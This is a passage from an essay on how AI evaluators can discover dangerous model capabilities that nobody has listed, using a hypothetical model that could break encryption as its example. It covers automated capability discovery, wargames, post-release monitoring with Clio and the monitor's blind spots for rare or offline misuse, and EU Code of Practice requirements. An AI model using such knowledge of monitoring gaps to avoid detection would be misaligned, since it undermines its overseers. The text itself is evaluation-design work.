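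Bownds (2012) describes one of the puzzles. The task is to fasten two heavy steel rings together using a long candle, a match and a two-inch steel cube. Melted wax is too weak to hold the rings. The word "wick" suggests burning, but a wick is also a piece of string. People who notice this can scrape the wax off against the edge of the cube and tie the rings together with the wick.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Stumped by a Problem?*, people trained in the technique solved more than 80% of eight problems. That was 67% more than untrained people solved, so the untrained group must have solved about half. The effect is large, but each problem had a solution that depended on an overlooked feature, which is what the technique helps people find. Evaluators don't know whether there is an unlisted use to find. McCaffrey also analysed 1,001 historic inventions and found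 that every inventor had noticed an obscure feature or function. These were all successful inventions, so they can't show how often people notice an obscure feature and invent nothing.

"Good at mathematics" brings to mind homework and research, just as "wick" brings to mind candles. Evaluators could divide the ability into proving statements, finding counterexamples, spotting hidden symmetries and speeding up calculations. They could then describe speeding up calculations without implying a purpose, as finding quick solutions where people expected slow ones.

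Evaluators will get fewer false leads if they next ask who depends on a problem staying slow to solve, rather than who would benefit from quick solutions. Airlines, delivery companies, drug designers and many others would benefit, and nearly all of them are harmless. But when evaluators ask who depends on the problem staying slow, they will think of cryptographers almost at once. They may also think of online casinos that shuffle cards by computer, and of cryptocurrencies, which rely on cryptography too. A small group could do all this in a day. The method fails when the description of an ability is too general. For example, every ability of a language model can be described as turning some text into other text, which doesn't suggest any particular use.

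### Changing the conditions

Buckingham's tables for the jet engine stopped at 350 mph. Evaluators can guard against the same mistake by listing the conditions a result depends on, such as the cost of an attempt, the model's speed, the number of copies and the tools available, and changing them to what might be normal in two years.

If each of these four conditions has three settings, there are 81 combinations. Evaluators who change one condition at a time need only nine tests, including the original. A tenth test, with every condition at its most favourable setting, would catch some uses that need several improvements at once.

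With the mathematical model, the number of copies could matter a lot. If each copy has a 2% chance of finding a useful idea, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 independent copies will find one. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower. But copies can disagree, as the two copies of Claude that assessed the HAWK idea did.

Imagining that expert work is much cheaper can also suggest uses. Evaluators could ask what would happen if expert mathematics cost $10 an hour, and which things are safe today only because experts are scarce. One answer is obscure ciphers that no cryptographer has had time to attack. Other answers, such as tax rules too complicated for most people to exploit, would be false leads for these evaluations, though they might be useful to a finance ministry.

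Exploratory engineering uses known science to work out whether people could build something that does not exist yet. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes a version in which researchers choose a specific technology, state their assumptions about how capable, fast and numerous the AI workers are, and estimate how long those workers would need to develop it.

Epoch AI's best example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. He derived an equation for the speed a rocket gains:

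Speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel)

A satellite in low orbit travels at roughly 8 km a second. To gain that much speed, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 2 km a second has to weigh 55 times as much with fuel as without. With an exhaust speed of 4 km a second, it has to weigh only about 7 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could therefore see that liquid fuels, whose exhaust is faster, might work where gunpowder would not.

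Epoch AI admits it picked examples to make its point and that the failures might look much worse. Exploratory engineering also starts with a technology somebody has already thought of, so it is better for checking a candidate than for finding one. Evaluators could use it to estimate how much progress 10,000 expert copies might make on a cipher in a month. That estimate would be much rougher than Tsiolkovsky's, because nobody has an equation for how much thought it takes to find a mathematical shortcut.

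### Starting from the harm

Evaluators can also imagine that a harm has already happened and then explain it. Psychologists call this prospective hindsight. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington tested it in 1989 and found that people gave more reasons for an event when they were told to treat it as certain. It made little difference whether people imagined the event in the past or the future. Other findings on how people explain past and future events are "apparently contradictory", according to *Temporal Perspective and Attributions*.

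The psychologist Gary Klein turned the idea into a popular exercise called the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. He wrote in 2007 that prospective hindsight makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The 1989 experiments counted reasons without checking whether they were correct, so they show only that people list more reasons. A longer list is still useful to evaluators looking for candidate uses.

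A team studying the mathematical model might be told that in 2029 someone published years of private hospital messages, and that the model's mathematics made this possible. The team would probably suggest that someone had broken the encryption. It might also suggest software flaws, which are already on the list, and statistical methods that put names back on anonymous medical records, which may be worth adding.

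If the team had started with a power cut instead, it might never have considered encryption. The method depends heavily on which harms people choose to explain. A vivid story can also seem more likely than it is, so its writers should not be the only ones to judge it.

### Games with people from other trades

Evaluators could set up games like those at the Naval War College, where players discovered things the staff had not planned for. The evaluators would give players access to a model, let them choose their own goals, and have opponents try to stop them. An umpire would decide whether each move was feasible, and the staff would write down every use the players tried.

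Exercises with AI have often fixed the goal in advance. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study by the research organisation RAND in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might have found other ways to do great harm with a model. The exercise was not designed to show this.

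For the mathematical model, the players might include a bank auditor, a bookmaker, a lottery official, a land surveyor and a company network engineer. The engineer would probably raise encryption early, because the job includes renewing the company's security certificates. The bookmaker would think of odds, and the auditor would think of false accounts that pass statistical checks. Most of their ideas would lead nowhere, but the players would know what their own trades depend on. Practising doctors found more than half of the new uses in the study of the 1998 drugs because they had similar knowledge of their own work.

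Paying twenty players $1,000 a day for three days would cost $60,000, less than Anthropic spent on computing for either of its cryptographic attacks in July. The evidence that such a game would work for AI is indirect, since it comes from navies and medicine. A game's results also depend on its rules, as the US Navy learned from *Ranger*, and on who is invited. A game without the network engineer might have missed encryption. Letting players try their ideas on the real model would correct some of the umpire's mistakes, though not those about attacks that take days of computing.

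### Letting models search

A model can propose far more tests than a team of people can. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", explore what another, the "subject", could do. Each round had four steps:

1. The scientist looks at a sample of tasks already in an archive and writes code for a new kind of task.
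2. It corrects errors, tries the task on the subject and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and throws it away if it adds nothing interesting.
4. The subject attempts the task several times. A program or another model scores the answers, and the result goes into the archive.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and legal questions. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of them clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with human judgments, but were slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks.

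The search was far from finished, since about 20% of proposals were still new at the end, compared with 27% over the whole run. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was used as the scientist instead, it found 2,873 new tasks for the same subject, in 46 groups. The number of abilities found therefore depended as much on the scientist as on the subject. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists.

A clearly stated task can still be flawed. The scientist once told GPT-4o to make a cipher by assigning each of the 26 letters to one of ten colours. Some letters would have to share a colour, so nobody could reliably decode the message. GPT-4o used animal names instead, which counted as a failure to follow instructions. Another task, presented as a surprising success at spatial reasoning, gave drawings that contradicted each other, because the object was seven units tall from the front and five from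 the side.

This method would have led evaluators to the word "cryptography" very cheaply, since it was among the subjects the scientists proposed. It would not have shown that the model could break a serious cipher, because the experiments used short written tasks, whereas Claude needed about 60 hours to find the attack on HAWK. An evaluator who spent five minutes on each of the 1,330 tasks would need about 111 hours to find out which ones mattered, and that time would cost far more than the computing.

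Lu and colleagues expected better models to make better scientists, and models have improved a great deal since. Petri, a related tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has one model probe another through long conversations. It looks mainly for bad behaviour, so researchers, who write its starting instructions, would need to write different ones to look for new uses. Evaluators could have a model identify, for each ability it finds, who relies on nobody having that ability.

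### Sorting the leads

All these methods produce more candidates than anyone can test properly. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would then combine the estimates. The teams would repeat this regularly so that people think of more possible catastrophes before they happen.

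The US government already does something like this for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive bomb in Atlanta, specifying the date, street corner and wind direction. Such details let underwriters calculate losses. They also reveal weak steps in a scenario, so the method can make people either more or less worried about a catastrophe. Keeping the teams apart helps because people who have spent weeks inventing a disaster may start to believe in it. Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model, not a trial. The method is also limited because underwriters can estimate losses only from disasters that someone has written down.

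Sorting leads before testing them could save a lot of money. Suppose the methods above produce 200 leads about the mathematical model. Testing them as hard as Anthropic tested HAWK would cost about $100,000 each, or $20 million in total. If a specialist first spends a day on each lead, at $1,000 a day, and picks the best ten for that testing, the total falls to $1.2 million.

The specialist might reject the right lead. Someone who knows that HAWK has withstood two years of expert review has good reason to think that trying to attack it would waste money. If each specialist rejects a real danger 30% of the time, two who judge independently will both reject it 9% of the time. Evaluators could therefore consult two specialists and keep any lead that either wants to test. The second opinion would cost $200,000, and evaluators would also have to pay to test more false leads.

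### Learning from use after release

People will discover some uses only after they start using a model. Developers can limit the damage from harmful ones by giving access in stages, first to a small group of vetted users and later to everyone, as OpenAI did with Astra's advanced cyber functions.

A small group also finds fewer uses. If one user in 10,000 discovers a particular use each month, a group of 500 will take 20 months on average to find it, while about five people in a group of 50,000 will find it in the first month. Staged access therefore works best when developers choose the first users for their expertise. A few dozen cryptographers would have tried the mathematical model on ciphers immediately, while 500 programmers might have spent months using it to improve their own programs.

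Once many people have access to a model, developers can look for patterns in how they use it without reading individual conversations. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system for this called Clio. It uses a model to summarise each conversation without identifying details, then groups similar summaries. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size. Using Clio, Anthropic found a network of accounts producing spam to influence search engines, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules.

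The minimum size protects privacy but hides rare uses. Analysts would probably notice if hundreds of people asked the mathematical model about the same signature scheme, but they could miss one person who spent a month attacking it, and they would see nothing if that person had downloaded the model. Developers can also watch public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of new uses, and pay outsiders who report problems.

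Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies must report a model's part in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, and in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. A researcher who uses a model to break a cipher in theory has caused neither. Evaluators therefore also need reports of what models can do, like the ones Anthropic and OpenAI made to the American government about the weaknesses they had found in encryption.

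New tools are another reason to test again, as GPT-4 Turbo's jump on buffer overflows showed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats the frontier of AI as changing with a model's tools, permissions and surroundings as well as with the model itself. If a company connected the mathematical model to software that checks proofs, the model could discard thousands of bad ideas without waiting for a person. Evaluators who then repeated only their old tests would still have no test for cryptography, so they would need to repeat the search for uses too. A sudden improvement in an apparently harmless skill is a good reason to repeat that search even when the tools have not changed.

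### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), companies may rely on the Code as evidence, but following it does not create a legal presumption that they have complied. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported that the Code had 29 signatories by February 2026. Full enforcement was due to begin that August.

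The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. Companies that follow it must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation.

They must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to privacy and economic security, which would cover breaking encryption, and risks to public mental health, which would cover the harm from AI companions that surprised most observers in 2025. A risk stays on the list only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale.

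The Code includes several of the methods above, at least as options. Companies can interview experts and ordinary people, and they must take account of what they learn from monitoring and incidents. They must also give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Companies normally cannot delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

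The Code also requires open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", but this requirement appears in the part about analysing risks that a company has already identified. On a narrow reading, a company could run open-ended tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks and never test it on anything else. However, the Code also requires companies to interpret it in light of its purpose, which favours a broader reading.

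The rules on retesting are stricter. A company must update its risk report if new tools, more computing power or further training materially change what a model can do. If it makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full assessment before offering the new version. A big enough improvement in mathematics would count, but the company would still have to notice that the improvement mattered for encryption.

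Companies' own frameworks did much worse on unlisted risks in late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria. All 12 got between 0% and 10% for processes to identify new kinds of risk. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that adversarial testing might turn up new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the three described a process for finding them.

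A company that matched the best of its competitors on each criterion would have scored 54% overall, three times the median, but no more than 10% on this criterion, because no company scored higher. Only Google DeepMind and Meta scored above 10% for tracking changes outside the model, such as the falling cost of getting the best performance out of it. Stelling and colleagues judged written commitments, so a company that searched widely without saying so would have scored badly.

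METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, had already published a better example of such a framework. It is based on the Code and includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. A METR template also has a heading for feeding the results back into the rest of the assessment, which none of the 12 companies had clearly committed to doing.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In May, OpenAI published a framework to show how it complies with the Code. It covers the same four risks that the Code specifies. OpenAI may also have looked for other risks, since companies describe that search separately, in reports to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic both tested unreleased models for cryptographic ability, which their published lists didn't name.

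Outside assessments can also steer attention towards the Code's four categories. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts existing safety benchmarks into those categories and uses them to grade models and companies. This makes companies' claims easier to check, but a model that could break encryption might get the same grade as one that could not, unless a cybersecurity benchmark happens to test for that ability.

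When the European Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned of a similar gap in the AI Office, where it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier" and work out what it meant for the Office. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong technical record.

### Helping attackers and overloading evaluators

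A published list of dangerous uses could give criminals ideas. The risk is greatest when the idea is the hard part and anyone with access to a model can do the rest. It is smaller for a use like breaking encryption, which attackers have always wanted to do.

Staying silent can also do harm, as it did to Germany in the Second World War. According to the National Academies, the Germans knew that strips of metal dropped from aircraft could confuse radar, and had tested such a weapon. They stopped the work because they feared the British would find out about it and develop a countermeasure. The British developed the same weapon anyway, and German radar crews were unprepared when Britain used it. Britain had also kept its version secret, but it continued the work, and the secrecy helped it achieve surprise.

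Evaluators can keep searching and choose carefully whom to tell. They can publish their methods and the broad kinds of harm they considered, and give the details first to people who can fix the problem. Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, which nobody was using, but kept its methods secret when the weakness was in encryption that people relied on.

The other objection is that a longer list leaves less time to test for each danger. Suppose evaluators list half of a model's dangerous uses and detect 80% of those they test for. If they extend the list to 70% of the uses without adding staff, their detection rate might fall to 50%. They would then catch 35% of all dangerous uses instead of 40%. If the model had a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing, the chance remaining after a clean result would be about 14% with the longer list, compared with about 13% with the shorter one.

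Evaluators can test a few dangers thoroughly and keep a longer list of dangers that they only watch. The National Academies compare early signs of a technological surprise to a smoke alarm, which gives people time to react. Each danger on the longer list would need its own alarm, in the form of a quick test. If a model passed, evaluators would move that danger to the short list. For a model that is newly strong at mathematics, they could test whether it can break a deliberately weakened cipher that earlier models had failed to break.
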